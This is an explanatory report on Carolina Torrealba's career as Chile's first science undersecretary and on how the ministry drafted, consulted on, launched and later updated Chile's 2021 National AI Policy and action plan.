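# Carolina Torrealba and Chile's first National AI Policy

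## Torrealba's career and the new science ministry

Carolina Torrealba Ruiz-Tagle is a Chilean biologist and science administrator who served as the country's first Undersecretary of Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation. An undersecretary is the second-ranking authority of a Chilean ministry, and Congress had created this one by a law of 2018. In October 2021, during Torrealba's term, the ministry launched Chile's first National AI Policy, a ten-year government policy on artificial intelligence. The policy is Torrealba's main connection to AI governance, since Torrealba's earlier career had no evident connection to computing. It is harder to say how much of the policy was Torrealba's own work. The minister, Andrés Couve, convened the experts, and a ministry team drafted the policy. The answer depends partly on what the law required of an undersecretary and how much of the ministry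 existed when Torrealba arrived.

### From biology to science administration

Torrealba earned a bachelor's degree in biology in 2004 and a doctorate in cellular and molecular biology in 2010, both at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile. The dates come from *Carolina Torrealba*, the Cartier Women's Initiative's short biography of Torrealba as a juror for its science and technology award. From 2011 to April 2018, Torrealba sat on the executive committee of Fundación Ciencia & Vida, a private non-profit institute for biological research and companies that grow out of it.

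Torrealba's job at Fundación Ciencia & Vida had more to do with the public side of science than with experiments. In a farewell notice, *Carolina Torrealba, Director of Communications and Special Projects* (2018), the institute credited Torrealba with international networking projects and with programmes in education and scientific culture. Torrealba also set up and ran the institute's press, Editorial Ciencia & Vida, and directed research into the history of science in Chile. That research led to *Pioneros: El inicio de la Biología experimental en Chile*, a book on the founders of experimental biology in the country. Torrealba also edited two other books.

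Torrealba moved into government in May 2018 as director of the Millennium Science Initiative, an economy ministry programme that funds scientific centres of excellence, and held the post until December. From July 2018 Torrealba also represented the state on the board of Fundación Chile, a private non-profit corporation that promotes innovation, according to Fundación Ciencia & Vida's *Carolina Torrealba, Former Member of the Board of our Foundation* (2019).

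Before becoming undersecretary, Torrealba had spent about seven years at a private institute and about seven months in public administration. Couve was a neuroscientist who had run the Millennium Institute of Biomedical Neuroscience, a research centre at the University of Chile. Both leaders of the new ministry were therefore life scientists, and most of the technical knowledge for its writing on AI had to come from other people.

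### Two starting dates

Biographies usually date Torrealba's appointment to December 2018. The official gazette dates it to September 2019. Both are right, because they record different acts.

President Sebastián Piñera named Couve and Torrealba to lead the ministry on 17 December 2018, at a ceremony in the government palace. Almost nine months later, on 6 September 2019, Piñera and Couve signed the decree that formally made Torrealba undersecretary from 9 September (Diario Oficial, *Nombra Subsecretaria de Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación a doña Carolina Torrealba*, 2019).

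The gap probably arose from the ministry's founding law, number 21.105, published in the Diario Oficial in August 2018 as *Crea el Ministerio de Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación* (2018). One of its transitional articles allowed the president to appoint the minister immediately to set up the ministry, but made no such allowance for the undersecretary. Posts in the undersecretariat, the department an undersecretary heads, depended on a separate staffing decree, which Torrealba's appointment cites among its legal grounds. No official text explicitly explains the delay, but the sequence suggests that in December 2018 the minister's post could be filled while the undersecretary's post did not yet legally exist. The decrees do not specify in what capacity Torrealba worked in the intervening months.

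The ministry was so new that Torrealba's appointment was its decree number 1 of 2019. The decree required Torrealba to start work without waiting for legal clearance, "for reasons of good service". The Comptroller General, who reviews the legality of government decrees, cleared it on 7 October but noted that it omitted the salary grade. The gazette published it on 26 November. Torrealba certified the copy, since certifying the ministry's documents is one of the undersecretary's jobs.

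The choice of date makes no difference for the AI policy, which was launched in October 2021, within Torrealba's term by either date. It does matter for 2019, because for most of that year, as the ministry took shape, she was doing the work of an office that did not yet legally exist.

### What the ministry replaced, and what 2019 had to produce

Before the law, the main public body for research funding was the National Commission for Scientific and Technological Research (CONICYT), which came under the education ministry. The law split CONICYT's role between the new ministry, which designs policy, and a new National Research and Development Agency (ANID), which executes and administers the ministry's programmes. A summary of the law by a research centre at the Catholic University, Centro de Políticas Públicas UC (2018), treats ANID as the continuation of CONICYT.

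ANID is a public service with its own legal personality and assets, rather than simply a department of the ministry. The state chooses ANID's director through its selection system for senior public managers. The national research fund, Chile's main competition for individual research projects, shows the division of labour between ministry and agency most clearly. Each year the ministry sets the overall sums for scientific and for technological development. ANID then calls the competition and must judge proposals mainly on their quality. Expert committees propose the awards, and the agency's director makes them. An undersecretary has no formal part in deciding who gets a grant.

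Most of this still had to be set up when Couve and Torrealba took over. The undersecretariat's official report on its first year, the Ministerio de Ciencia's *Balance de Gestión Integral Año 2019*, lists three main tasks: creating the undersecretariat, restructuring CONICYT into ANID, and appointing and installing the regional offices.

The first two each needed a staffing decree. The new ministry prepared the decrees with the education and economy ministries, and the gazette published them in September 2019. The undersecretariat opened on 1 October. At the end of December it had 34 employees, plus nine people on fee contracts, and was still looking for a building.

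The regional offices came more slowly. Under the law, the ministry would begin with five regional secretariats, each covering one or more regions, and would have up to ten years to open the rest. A decree of December 2019 placed the first five in the capitals of the Antofagasta, Valparaíso, Biobío, Los Ríos and Magallanes regions. By the end of the year, every secretariat except the northern one had a regional secretary.

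The ministry also had to take over existing programmes from other parts of the state. In March 2019 Piñera announced that the economy ministry's Innovation Division would move to the undersecretariat from 2020. Officials reviewed the division's programmes and left ordinary entrepreneurship and business innovation with the economy ministry, but moved research and development, science-based innovation, technology transfer and advanced training. Explora, an outreach programme started in 1995, came from CONICYT and became the ministry's Science and Society Division on 1 January 2020. For the first time the government drew up a single budget for the whole field. Projected spending for 2020 was 6.2 per cent above the 2019 budget, about twice the growth rate of public spending as a whole.

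The ministry also began a general science policy, separate from the AI policy. Its founding law requires a National Policy on Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation for each presidential term, with an action plan that names the responsible public bodies, deadlines and indicators. During 2019 the ministry wrote a base document, chose four main themes, held discussions in Santiago and the regions, and took contributions from self-organised groups. In all, 1,027 people took part. The ministry later used much the same method for the AI policy.

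It is hard to say how much of this was Torrealba's doing. Ministerio de Ciencia credited "the authorities", meaning Couve and Torrealba together, with setting up the ministry. Torrealba legally headed the undersecretariat from September, and according to the biography for the Cartier award, Piñera gave both of them the task of building the ministry.

### How minister and undersecretary divide the work

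The founding law lists the parts of the ministry as the minister, the undersecretary and the regional secretariats, and leaves the internal structure to a later regulation. It also makes the undersecretary technical secretary of the Interministerial Committee, which the science minister chairs. On this committee, the ministers of science, finance, economy and education advise the president on general science policy.

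The rest is in the regulation, *Aprueba reglamento que determina la estructura interna del Ministerio de Ciencia, Tecnología* (2020). It is dated 30 March 2020, but Diario Oficial did not publish it until 19 November, less than a month before the ministry opened its public consultation on the draft AI policy. The main duties are as follows.

| Matter | Minister | Undersecretary |
|---|---|---|
| Policies, plans and programmes | Proposes them to the president | Carries out whatever the minister delegates |
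| Interministerial Committee | Chairs it | Acts as technical secretary |
| Regional offices and ANID | Directs the ministry as a whole | Coordinates the regional offices, and the ministry's dealings with ANID |
| Other ministries | Leads coordination on public research institutes | Works with their undersecretaries on common action |
| Internal management | Exercises hierarchical control | Oversees administration and issues instructions |
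| Minister's absence | May delegate powers | Stands in for the minister |

Under this division of duties, a national AI policy is the minister's responsibility. The minister's first listed duty is to propose policies to the president. The undersecretary's listed duties do not include this and are mostly coordination and management, which is substantial work in a ministry with 34 employees and five regional offices to open.

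The Public Policy Division, whose tasks include proposing the content of policies and following them up, sat within the undersecretariat that Torrealba headed. Its chief, however, serves at the exclusive confidence of the minister, who can also delegate powers directly to division heads without going through the undersecretary. A policy document could therefore pass through Torrealba's department without Torrealba having shaped it. Couve could also have delegated a large part of the work to Torrealba, which the regulation would not show. Her job description makes a managing role more likely than a drafting one, but only the records of how the ministry wrote the AI policy can settle the matter.

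### After March 2022

Torrealba left office with Piñera's government on 11 March 2022, the day Gabriel Boric became president, two and a half years after being formally appointed. Diario Oficial's *Acepta renuncia al cargo de Subsecretaria de Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación* (2022) records that Piñera and Couve accepted Torrealba's voluntary resignation, effective that day.

The new undersecretary, Carolina Gainza Cortés, certified that decree for the gazette. Gainza, a sociologist who studies digital literature, held the post until November 2024. She is easy to confuse with Torrealba because they share a first name and a title, and both spoke publicly on AI. Any remark on AI made by the serving undersecretary between 11 March 2022 and November 2024 is Gainza's.

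Torrealba went back to research administration, this time at a university. By May 2023 she was vice-rector for research and doctorates at Universidad Andrés Bello (UNAB), and she gave the lecture that opened the academic year at its Concepción campus. *Dra. Carolina Torrealba*, a report in the regional newspaper El Sur, shows that she was still interested in the history she had written about in *Pioneros*. She told the students that Chilean science began with a few almost "quixotic" figures. A period of strong institution-building followed between 1925 and 1965, ending in the creation of CONICYT, and then a longer period of growth and complexity, with the new ministry among its milestones. She argued that Chile needed far more ambitious efforts to turn scientific knowledge into public well-being, and that companies founded on research were one of the most powerful ways to do it.

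Torrealba still holds the UNAB post. The university's yearbook, *Anuario 2025* (2026), lists Torrealba on the rector's committee and reports more than 66,000 students. It also reports 26 patent filings in 2025, up from five in 2021, the year before Torrealba left government, though the rector credits all the faculties with the research gains.

In August 2026 Torrealba, the former undersecretary, criticized changes in science funding under Ximena Lincolao, who had been science minister since March. In an interview with Victoria García for the magazine The Clinic, *Carolina Torrealba, exsubsecretaria de Ciencia por Lincolao* (García, 2026), Torrealba said that if the agenda behind the changes was to close the ministry, it would be better to bring it into the open. Cooperativa's *En medio de conflicto con Lincolao, renunció la subsecretaria de Ciencias* (2026) reported that Carolina Rossi, then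 undersecretary, resigned in November amid a conflict with Lincolao. Rossi had taken over half a year earlier, after Rafael Araos resigned.

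## How the policy was drafted and put to the public

Work on the AI policy began before Torrealba formally held office. In the first half of 2019 the science ministry worked with the economy ministry and the General Secretariat of the Presidency, which manages the government's dealings with Congress, to compare the AI strategies that other countries had published. Officials also looked for AI projects across the Chilean state and found more than 30 in public services, some still being designed and others already running. Couve took the results to Piñera, according to *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, the draft policy that the ministry later put to consultation.

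In August 2019 Piñera ordered the ministry to write a national AI policy and an action plan. Chilean officials described the order in their 2020 reply to a World Intellectual Property Organization survey, *Cuestionario sobre las políticas de inteligencia artificial*. They wrote that the aim was to empower Chileans to use and develop AI and to encourage debate about its ethical, legal, economic and social consequences.

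### The Senate's parallel study

A Senate commission on science and the future, chaired by Senator Guido Girardi, had meanwhile been preparing its own case for a strategy. It gave the work to a technical committee of twelve, coordinated by José Rodríguez, an electrical engineer at UNAB. The committee's study, *Inteligencia Artificial para Chile* (Senado de Chile, 2019), found that Chile had too few AI specialists and no general programme for teaching the subject in schools. It also warned that AI would displace workers and that systems trained on past human decisions could repeat the biases in those decisions. About a hundred experts contributed over seven months, according to *Comisión Futuro propone estrategia de inteligencia artificial para Chile*, a notice from the engineering research centre AC3E.

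The commission gave Piñera the study in September, a month after the order, so the finished document cannot have prompted the order, although the government may well have known what was coming. José Rodríguez and his colleagues Néstor Becerra and Juan Velásquez belonged to a group that met Piñera to ask for a strategy. Rodríguez told Cifuentes (2019), in *Tres científicos analizan la irrupción de la inteligencia artificial*, that in every country the government had developed such policies and the president had led them.

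### The experts and the ministries

Couve convened ten experts in September 2019. After the Senate study arrived, the ministry added two of the academics who had led it, bringing the expert committee to twelve. The ministry did not name the two in its accounts. Four of the twelve, Becerra, José Rodríguez, Álvaro Soto and Velásquez, had sat on the Senate's technical committee. José Rodríguez was probably one of the two additions, since he had coordinated that committee.

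| Member | Field | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Marcelo Arenas | Computer science | Catholic University; director of a research institute on data |
| Néstor Becerra | Electrical engineering | University of Chile |
| Raphael Bergoeing | Economics | President of the National Productivity Commission |
| Alberto Cerda | Law | University of Chile; Ford Foundation |
| Aisén Etcheverry | Law | Director of ANID |
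| María Paz Hermosilla | Public administration | Director of GobLab, Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez |
| César Hidalgo | Physics | Chair at an AI institute in Toulouse |
| María Pérez | Economics | Data science lead at Airbnb |
| Andrea Rodríguez | Spatial information science | Vice-rector for research, University of Concepción |
| José Rodríguez | Electrical engineering | UNAB |
| Álvaro Soto | Computer science | Catholic University |
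| Juan Velásquez | Information engineering | University of Chile |

Half the committee's members were engineers or computer scientists. Pérez was the only one whose listed post was at a company, and none came from a trade union or a consumer group, although the draft had chapters on work and on consumers. Etcheverry ran ANID, so the committee was not wholly external.

A group run by the ministry coordinated the work and wrote the policy, while the committee's experts contributed ideas and reviewed the proposal. The clearest description of this arrangement comes from Andrea Rodríguez, a committee member, in *Hacia una política chilena de inteligencia artificial, nacida en contexto de pandemia*.

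The science ministry also led a committee of public bodies. The committee had 17 members, according to the ministry's edition of the final policy, in a copy listed as Ministerio de Ciencia's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2023). They were twelve ministries, including science, and five other institutions, among them ANID, the state development agency CORFO and the judiciary. The health, environment and women's ministries are not on the list, even though the draft had a chapter on gender and objectives on climate change. This group was separate from the statutory Interministerial Committee of four ministers, though the two are easy to confuse. In the version of the policy published in the gazette, the government called the AI group an "Interministerial Team" instead.

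### Roundtables, webinars and three different totals

The first two regional roundtables, in Araucanía and Los Ríos, took place in November 2019. In February 2020 the ministry opened the process to everyone. It published a tentative table of contents and invited people to send in documents or hold their own roundtables. It still expected to launch the policy in 2020, but officials warned in the reply to OMPI that COVID-19 could disrupt the timetable. Andrea Rodríguez later confirmed that the pandemic had delayed the work.

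There were 69 regional roundtables and 70 self-organised ones. In each kind, about a third of the participants came from industry and a minority were academics. The ministry also held 15 webinars, with 14 women and 14 men as speakers. In the draft, it called this stage unprecedented among the world's AI strategies but offered no comparison to support this. It left the claim out of the final text.

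The official participation figures differ between documents. In the draft, the ministry counted more than 1,300 people who answered the open call and 400 who attended regional roundtables, or about 1,700 in total. Its report on the consultation, Ministerio de Ciencia's *Consulta Pública de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021), gives a total of more than 7,000. The decree that approved the policy, Diario Oficial's *Aprueba Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021), gives more than 8,000.

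The difference almost certainly comes from the webinars, for which the ministry published two attendance figures. Its edition of the final policy gives 5,300 in the summary and 6,600 a few pages later. Adding the 1,700 to each gives totals of 7,000 and 8,300. The higher total may count some people twice, since 6,600 is exactly 5,300 plus the 1,300 from the open call. The ministry did not explain how it reached either attendance figure.

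Most of the people in both totals had attended a webinar, and anyone who attended three may be counted three times, so neither total measures how many people helped shape the text. In its consultation report, the ministry attributed the 7,000 to the committees and roundtables without mentioning webinars, which makes the participation sound deeper than it was. The better estimate of how many people contributed before the draft is 1,700, though it may also count some people more than once.

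### What 209 responses can show

The online consultation on the draft ran from 15 December 2020 to 27 January 2021, six weeks that included Christmas and part of the Chilean summer holidays. People could answer anonymously, without registering, for themselves or for an organisation, and could skip sections. The ministry received 209 responses, about 14 per cent of them from organisations.

Men made up 71.3 per cent of respondents and women 21.1 per cent; the rest chose neither option or preferred not to say. Just over half, 50.7 per cent, lived in the Santiago region, which has about 40 per cent of Chile's population. Nobody from the Antofagasta, Maule or O'Higgins regions responded. Respondents differed most from the population in education. Of the 209 respondents, 21.1 per cent had a doctorate, compared with well under 1 per cent of Chilean adults, and another 37.8 per cent had a master's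 degree. Only three people gave technical training as their highest level of education, although the draft had an objective on teaching AI in technical colleges.

Of the respondents, 47.1 per cent strongly agreed with the general objective and 40.1 per cent agreed, about 87 per cent in all. These percentages fit a total of 187 answers rather than 209, which would mean that 163 people were in favour, 15 were against and nine were neutral or unsure.

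That result cannot be read as Chilean public opinion, because people chose for themselves whether to respond. A margin of error would not help, since it assumes that respondents are selected at random. People with a professional interest in AI had a good reason to work through a draft of about 80 pages. Those who distrusted the technology, or had never heard of the consultation, were much less likely to do so. The agreement figures were also of little use in choosing between proposals, since nearly every item scored above 80 per cent. The objective on AI skills in schools reached 93.6 per cent.

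The written comments were more useful, because a sound objection is worth having however few people make it. Such a well-educated group was likely to catch technical mistakes and weak arguments, but much less likely to notice problems that mainly affect people with little schooling or people in the three unrepresented regions.

### What the ministry changed

The first part of the draft policy, on "enabling factors", listed infrastructure first, then talent, then data. Respondents objected, asking why buying equipment should come before developing people. The ministry replied in the consultation report that it had not meant the order as a ranking, but it accepted the argument that skilled people would allow Chile to supply AI solutions instead of only consuming technology made elsewhere. It then ranked talent first, infrastructure second and data third.

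The final text does follow that order, although moving a chapter does not commit anyone to spending more on it. The respondents also had a better case than the ministry's reply suggested, because the draft's short definition of this part mentioned only data and infrastructure, not talent. The final definition includes all three.

The general objective changed much more, and the ministry's explanation is less convincing. Respondents had approved a sentence about empowering the country to use and develop AI while encouraging debate on its ethical dilemmas and its regulatory, social and economic consequences. The final objective is to place Chile at the global forefront of AI, with research and innovation that build new capacities and contribute to sustainable development and quality of life. It drops the call for debate, which had been part of Piñera's order. The ministry explained that it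 had merged a separate "mission" and "vision", but the draft had presented a single general objective. The ministry also printed the 87 per cent agreement in its edition of the final policy, although respondents had agreed with the draft objective and not the final one.

The ministry also cut the draft's six cross-cutting principles to four. It reported that it had merged "safe AI" and "AI in society" into "inclusive AI", which is mostly accurate. The passages on transparency, collective deliberation and regional differences did move there, but much of the material on secure data and risk assessment went into the first principle, on human well-being, whose title now includes human rights and security. The draft's inclusive principle had singled out gender and children, and the final text adds sexual diversity, indigenous peoples, people with disabilities and vulnerable parts of the economy.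 Sustainable development remains the second of the four principles, although the ministry reported that it had absorbed it into the general objective.

A new objective, 1.1.3 in the final text, promises training in the use, development and critical analysis of AI for all the country's workers. The draft had already discussed retraining people whose jobs machines might take over, and according to the ministry, the objective grew out of a measure in the section on technical education. The change gave workers already in jobs their own objective, alongside those for schoolchildren and students. Another new objective, 1.1.6, commits the state to forecasting demand for AI specialists and keeping its training plans up to date.

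On infrastructure, the ministry said it had replaced an objective about open data with one about making Chile a hub for the southern hemisphere, but the hub was already in the draft. A second reported change is easier to confirm. Respondents found the explanation of 5G mobile networks too long and said it proposed little action, and in the final text the ministry moved the explanation to a footnote and promised to speed up the network's construction. The consultation report is a good guide to respondents' objections but is less reliable about what the ministry changed.

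### Doubts about the result

Before the policy was final, the expert Andrea Rodríguez wrote in an assessment that the gaps it was supposed to close were still not entirely clear, and that its impact would depend on money and on commitment lasting beyond one government. Rodríguez also expected the state to favour training and private-sector innovation over public funding for AI research.

When the government presented its update to the 2021 policy in 2024, Claudia López, a computer scientist at Universidad Técnica Federico Santa María, told Radio Nuevo Mundo (*Con más de 100 acciones comprometidas para 2026 ministra de Ciencia presenta*, 2024) that the earlier policy had seemed to cover employability, culture, digital violence and other subjects less well. She took their inclusion in the update as a sign that officials had listened to the later consultation meetings and surveys. The 2021 policy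 did have a chapter on work, so her criticism is partly one of degree. It fits the profile of the 209 respondents, who were unlikely as a group to raise every social concern.

### Torrealba's part in the drafting

The opening page of the draft lists Couve as minister and Torrealba as undersecretary. It then credits the writing and editing to the ministry's Future Team: Demián Arancibia, Carlos Ávila, María José Caro, Natalia González, José A. Guridi and Andrea Rivera. Guridi also coordinated the work. In the final edition, Ávila joined Guridi as coordinator and Jacinta Girardi joined the writers. The same credits, which include neither Couve nor Torrealba, appear in the action plan, Ministerio de Ciencia's *Plan de Acción, Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*.

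Torrealba's name on the draft is weak evidence that she wrote it. The Ministerio de Ciencia printed the same two names and titles at the front of *Mesa Capacidades Institucionales*, a report on a different subject, where they only identify who was in charge.

According to that report, Torrealba facilitated a roundtable on institutional capacities for the general science policy on 29 January 2020. The ministry chose facilitators for their leadership in a subject, and the facilitators steered the emphasis and pace of the conversation. The eleven participants, including two winners of national science prizes, discussed how the new ministry should work with the rest of the state and with the public. The ministry published their comments anonymously, so none of them can be attributed to Torrealba.

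The ministry published the science policy in October 2020. One of its four parts, "Future", provided for an AI policy and action plan. Officials later presented the AI policy as carrying out that commitment, although Piñera had ordered it 14 months before the science policy came out. Torrealba's roundtable belonged to the science policy's part on institutions.

The draft AI policy credits the minister with presenting the initial analysis to Piñera and convening the experts, while the final edition credits the ministry as a whole. The draft, the consultation report, the final edition and the decree do not mention Torrealba selecting experts, leading an AI roundtable or revising the text. She may still have given informal advice or supervision, which such documents would not normally record.

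Torrealba's office had a formal role near the end of the process. On 24 June 2021, the statutory Interministerial Committee, for which the undersecretary acts as technical secretary, heard how the AI policy had been prepared. It agreed to propose that the president go ahead with the policy and took responsibility for overseeing its execution. The Diario Oficial records the agreement but not what Torrealba contributed to the meeting. Piñera and Couve signed the decree, dated 20 September 2021. Torrealba's signature appears below theirs, certifying the copy.

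## What the 2021 policy and action plan said, and what followed

Couve presented the finished policy and its action plan on 28 October 2021 at the observatory on Cerro Calán in Santiago, a year and a half late. The government had planned the launch for April 2020 and then for early 2021, according to *AI National Policy* (2025), an entry in the policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD attributes the first postponement to social unrest in Chile and COVID-19.

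Torrealba took part in the launch, along with ANID director Etcheverry, senators from the commission behind the parallel study, academics and technology entrepreneurs. In statements reported by the newspaper Semanario Local, Couve said that the policy would help people understand the advantages and risks of AI, while Torrealba spoke mainly about data. She said that Chile needed a new way of thinking about data science that would close social gaps instead of widening them. She credited the policy to joint work with leading experts and did not claim to have helped write it.

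### A decree, not a law

The gazette published the decree on 3 December, five weeks after the launch. It approves the text of the policy but does not include the action plan. Congress did not vote on either document. The decree gives ministries and public services a direction but sets no fines and puts no duties on companies. Its promises typically begin with "we will promote" or "we will encourage". Where the ministry thought Chile might need binding rules, it promised to review existing ones or support a bill.

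This was partly deliberate. In the ethics chapter, the ministry argued that laws are too rigid for a technology that changes so quickly. It promised instead an "agile" institution that would set requirements for responsible AI without over-regulating. The institution would also advise existing regulators, write good-practice guides and look into regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under supervision and with looser rules.

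### What the government promised

The policy's formal objective was to place Chile at the global forefront of AI. In the summary of its own edition, the Ministry of Science added the goal of passing the OECD average and becoming the most advanced country in Latin America and the Caribbean by 2031. The decree has a softer version of this goal, outside the formal objective. Several of its narrower targets, on specialists, research and women's participation, also refer to the OECD average. But the ministry admitted in the same text that Chile had no indicators or baselines for its use of AI, so nobody could say how far the country was from some of these targets.

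The policy has four principles: human well-being, sustainable development, inclusion, and "globalised and evolving AI". The fourth ties Chile to international agreements such as the OECD's AI principles, but leaves it free to take a different approach from the countries of the northern hemisphere.

The commitments fall under three axes. Under enabling factors, the government promised to bring AI into schools and technical colleges, train teachers and increase the number of people with master's degrees and doctorates in AI. Chile then had about one person in research and development for every thousand workers, roughly an eighth of the OECD average. On infrastructure, the government promised to build fibre-optic and 5G networks faster and to create a digital link to Asia, when only 57 per cent of homes had a residential internet connection. On data, it promised a new personal data law, common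 standards for the state's own data, and shared repositories to which companies in the same industry would contribute anonymised data.

The axis on development and adoption covers research, business and the state. The government wanted more joint projects between universities and companies, more venture capital for start-ups and AI courses for executives. An economy ministry survey had found that only 2.2 per cent of companies used data analysis. For the state, the policy includes training for officials, new purchasing rules and a census of the AI systems in public bodies. The ministry wrote that these were needed because public bodies were buying systems without understanding them, and that such mistakes carry greater risks in the state than in business.

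The third axis, on ethics, law and socioeconomic impacts, is the most varied:

- **Ethics:** The government promised to review existing rules that affect fundamental rights and to recommend standards for algorithmic transparency, meaning clear information about how automated decisions work.
- **Jobs:** It promised to identify vulnerable occupations and help workers move to new ones. The forecasts it cited differ widely. Some put 42 to 52 per cent of occupations at risk of automation, while the consultancy PwC expected automation to affect about 1 per cent of jobs at first and 28 per cent by the end of the 2030s.
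- **Consumers:** Companies should tell customers when they use AI and how it reaches a decision that affects them, such as refusing a service.
- **Intellectual property:** The ministry saw a consensus that machines cannot own patents or copyrights. It left open which AI systems people should be able to patent.
- **Cybersecurity:** It promised to include AI in the next national cybersecurity policy and to support bills on computer crime and critical infrastructure.
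- **Gender:** It aimed to raise women's participation in AI to at least the OECD average, if necessary with quotas, and to check important systems for discrimination.

### An action plan made mostly of recommendations

At the launch the ministry announced 185 measures, but it numbered only 184 in the action plan. Each has a responsible body, a starting year and a status. The status is "Confirmed" if the responsible body had agreed to carry out the measure, and "Recommendation" if participants had proposed it but the body had not agreed. The number of measures in each chapter is as follows.

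| Chapter | Measures | Under way or done | Confirmed | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | 35 | 12 | 0 | 23 |
| Infrastructure | 14 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Data | 16 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| Development and adoption | 48 | 11 | 5 | 32 |
| Ethics | 11 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Jobs | 13 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Consumers | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Intellectual property and culture | 19 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Cybersecurity | 9 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
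| Gender | 15 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| **Total** | **184** | **39** | **36** | **109** |

Nearly three-fifths of the plan consisted of proposals that no public body had accepted. The government had made the most progress on talent, infrastructure and data, and much less on protecting people. Only two of the 71 measures in the third axis were under way. More than half of that axis's confirmed measures came from the chapter on intellectual property and culture, where the patent office and the culture ministry had agreed to every measure.

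The gender chapter shows one likely reason for the gaps. The plan makes the women's ministry wholly or partly responsible for nine of its 15 measures, but that ministry was not on the committee of public bodies that worked on the policy, and all nine measures were still recommendations.

The deadlines are weak too. The ministry had promised in the policy that the plan would set time limits for the coming decade, but the plan gives starting years, none later than 2022, and almost no end dates. About half the measures were due to start in 2022, and Piñera's government left office that March. The plan also shows signs of hasty editing. A measure to place people with doctorates in technology companies appears twice, once as under way and once as a recommendation. Three other measures are marked "under way" with a starting year of 2022, although the ministry launched the plan in October 2021.

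The plan lists no costs. Semanario Local reported a public investment of 26 billion pesos (about 32 million US dollars at the time) but gave no period or breakdown. If the money was meant for the whole decade, it came to about three million dollars a year for a policy that included national networks and school reform, though some of those projects had their own budgets.

Juan Velásquez, a member of the government's expert committee, raised this problem on the day of the launch. El Mercurio's *Chile da a conocer su primera política de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021) quotes him as saying that the work could not succeed without the necessary resources. He wanted an assigned budget and a leader, a minister or, preferably, the president. He also said that the work had to become a policy of the state and not of one government. Oversight by the Interministerial Committee only partly meets his request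 for a leader, and the decree assigns no budget.

### The risks it covered and the ones it left out

The policy deals mainly with harms from AI systems that were already in use or close to it. These harms include biased decisions, loss of privacy, surveillance through face recognition and other biometric methods, opaque algorithms, unfair treatment of customers and job losses. The ministry also discussed attacks on AI systems, attackers who use AI, and the energy used in training. It repeated a forecast that training algorithms would use half the world's electricity by 2030, which now looks far too high.

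For most of these risks, the policy offers studies, guides, pilots or training. It does not ban any use of AI, including biometric surveillance. It does not discuss AI-generated disinformation, the use of AI to help make biological or chemical weapons, or the possibility of people losing control of advanced systems. In the cybersecurity chapter, the ministry lists less human intervention among the benefits of AI. The policy comes closest to planning for more powerful systems when it promises regular foresight exercises on emerging technologies and "risky scenarios".

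The consultation draft had described general AI, a system that could match people across most intellectual tasks, as remote or hypothetical. The final text does not discuss general AI. Removing the passage avoided a forecast that would later have looked wrong, but it also left the subject out of a policy meant to last until 2031. ChatGPT appeared 13 months after the launch. By late 2026, AI agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

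The omission is understandable, since few governments were planning for such systems in 2021. The lack of a fixed date for reviewing the policy is harder to excuse, because the ministry itself wrote that AI required constant revision.

### One promise followed to its outcome

In the policy, the government promised to advance a pending bill to update Chile's personal data law and to draw on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Measure 50 of the action plan proposed giving the bill "immediate discussion", the strongest form of urgency a Chilean president can request from Congress. The measure was only a recommendation, although the presidency was one of the bodies responsible for it.

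The bill moved more slowly than that. It entered Congress in 2017, was still in its first chamber when the ministry wrote the plan, and became Law 21.719 only in December 2024, under Boric. The law creates a data protection agency that can impose fines, and it gives people rights over automated decisions that significantly affect them. Congress allowed a long preparation period, setting the law to take effect on 1 December 2026.

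The government of 2021 named the right reform, but it neither started the bill nor finished it. The AI policy may have added a little pressure, but the law would probably have passed without it, since the bill was older than the policy and applied to every organisation that handles personal data, not just those using AI.

### The 2024 update

Etcheverry became science minister in March 2023. Mediabanco reported that a month later she recalled the experts who had advised the ministry on the 2021 policy and added new members. Gainza, as undersecretary, co-led the meeting, which was held to plan a response to the consequences of AI, including ChatGPT. Etcheverry had sat on the original committee, which helps to explain why the new government revised the policy instead of replacing it.

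UNESCO also assessed how well prepared Chile was to apply the agency's recommendation on the ethics of AI. More than 300 people took part in discussions between June and September 2023, and UNESCO published the results in October. From January to March 2024, the ministry held an online consultation on the ethics axis alone and received 640 responses, about three times as many as in the first consultation. These figures come from the decree that approved the update, Ministerio de Ciencia's *Aprueba actualización de la "Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial"* (2025).

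Etcheverry presented the update in May 2024, saying "Chile decides to be a protagonist", according to Semanario Local. Its action plan has 177 actions, slightly fewer than the first plan, and covers subjects including dedicated AI research funds, which respond to part of the earlier criticism about money. The gazette did not publish the decree until January 2025.

The update keeps the three axes and the 2031 horizon but changes the emphasis. The objective is now to encourage the ethical and responsible development and use of AI, and no longer mentions the global forefront. The new text covers generative AI and adds two safeguards that the 2021 principles lacked: people should be able to control and monitor AI systems properly, and should know when they are dealing with one. In the decree, the ministry described the policy as having become a policy of the state. Velásquez had asked for that,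 and he got it, since a government of the opposite political side had kept the policy and its end date.

### Which results belong to the 2021 policy

In the 2025 decree, the Ministry of Science listed what Chile had done since the first version of the policy. The list includes a National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA), a smaller research group on the future of AI, doctoral scholarships in AI, 5G networks, the region's first doctorate in AI, the Ethical Algorithms project, and a circular on the use of AI in the state.

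Three of these closely match measures in the 2021 plan, but all three had begun before the launch. The ministry had piloted the scholarships in 2020, and the telecommunications authorities were already running the 5G tenders. Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez had been working on the Ethical Algorithms project since 2020, with money from the Inter-American Development Bank. The project later produced tools to help public bodies and their suppliers build AI responsibly. The finance ministry reported that Etcheverry described these tools as part of the AI policy's action plan. The policy gave the three projects a common framework and perhaps some protection when the government changed.

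The other results are harder to attribute to the policy or the plan. The plan does not name CENIA, but it makes a similar recommendation, to fund a Millennium institute for AI. The doctorate fits the policy's aims but does not match any particular measure. Boric's government issued the circular, although the 2021 plan had mentioned a presidential instruction as one way to encourage ethical use.

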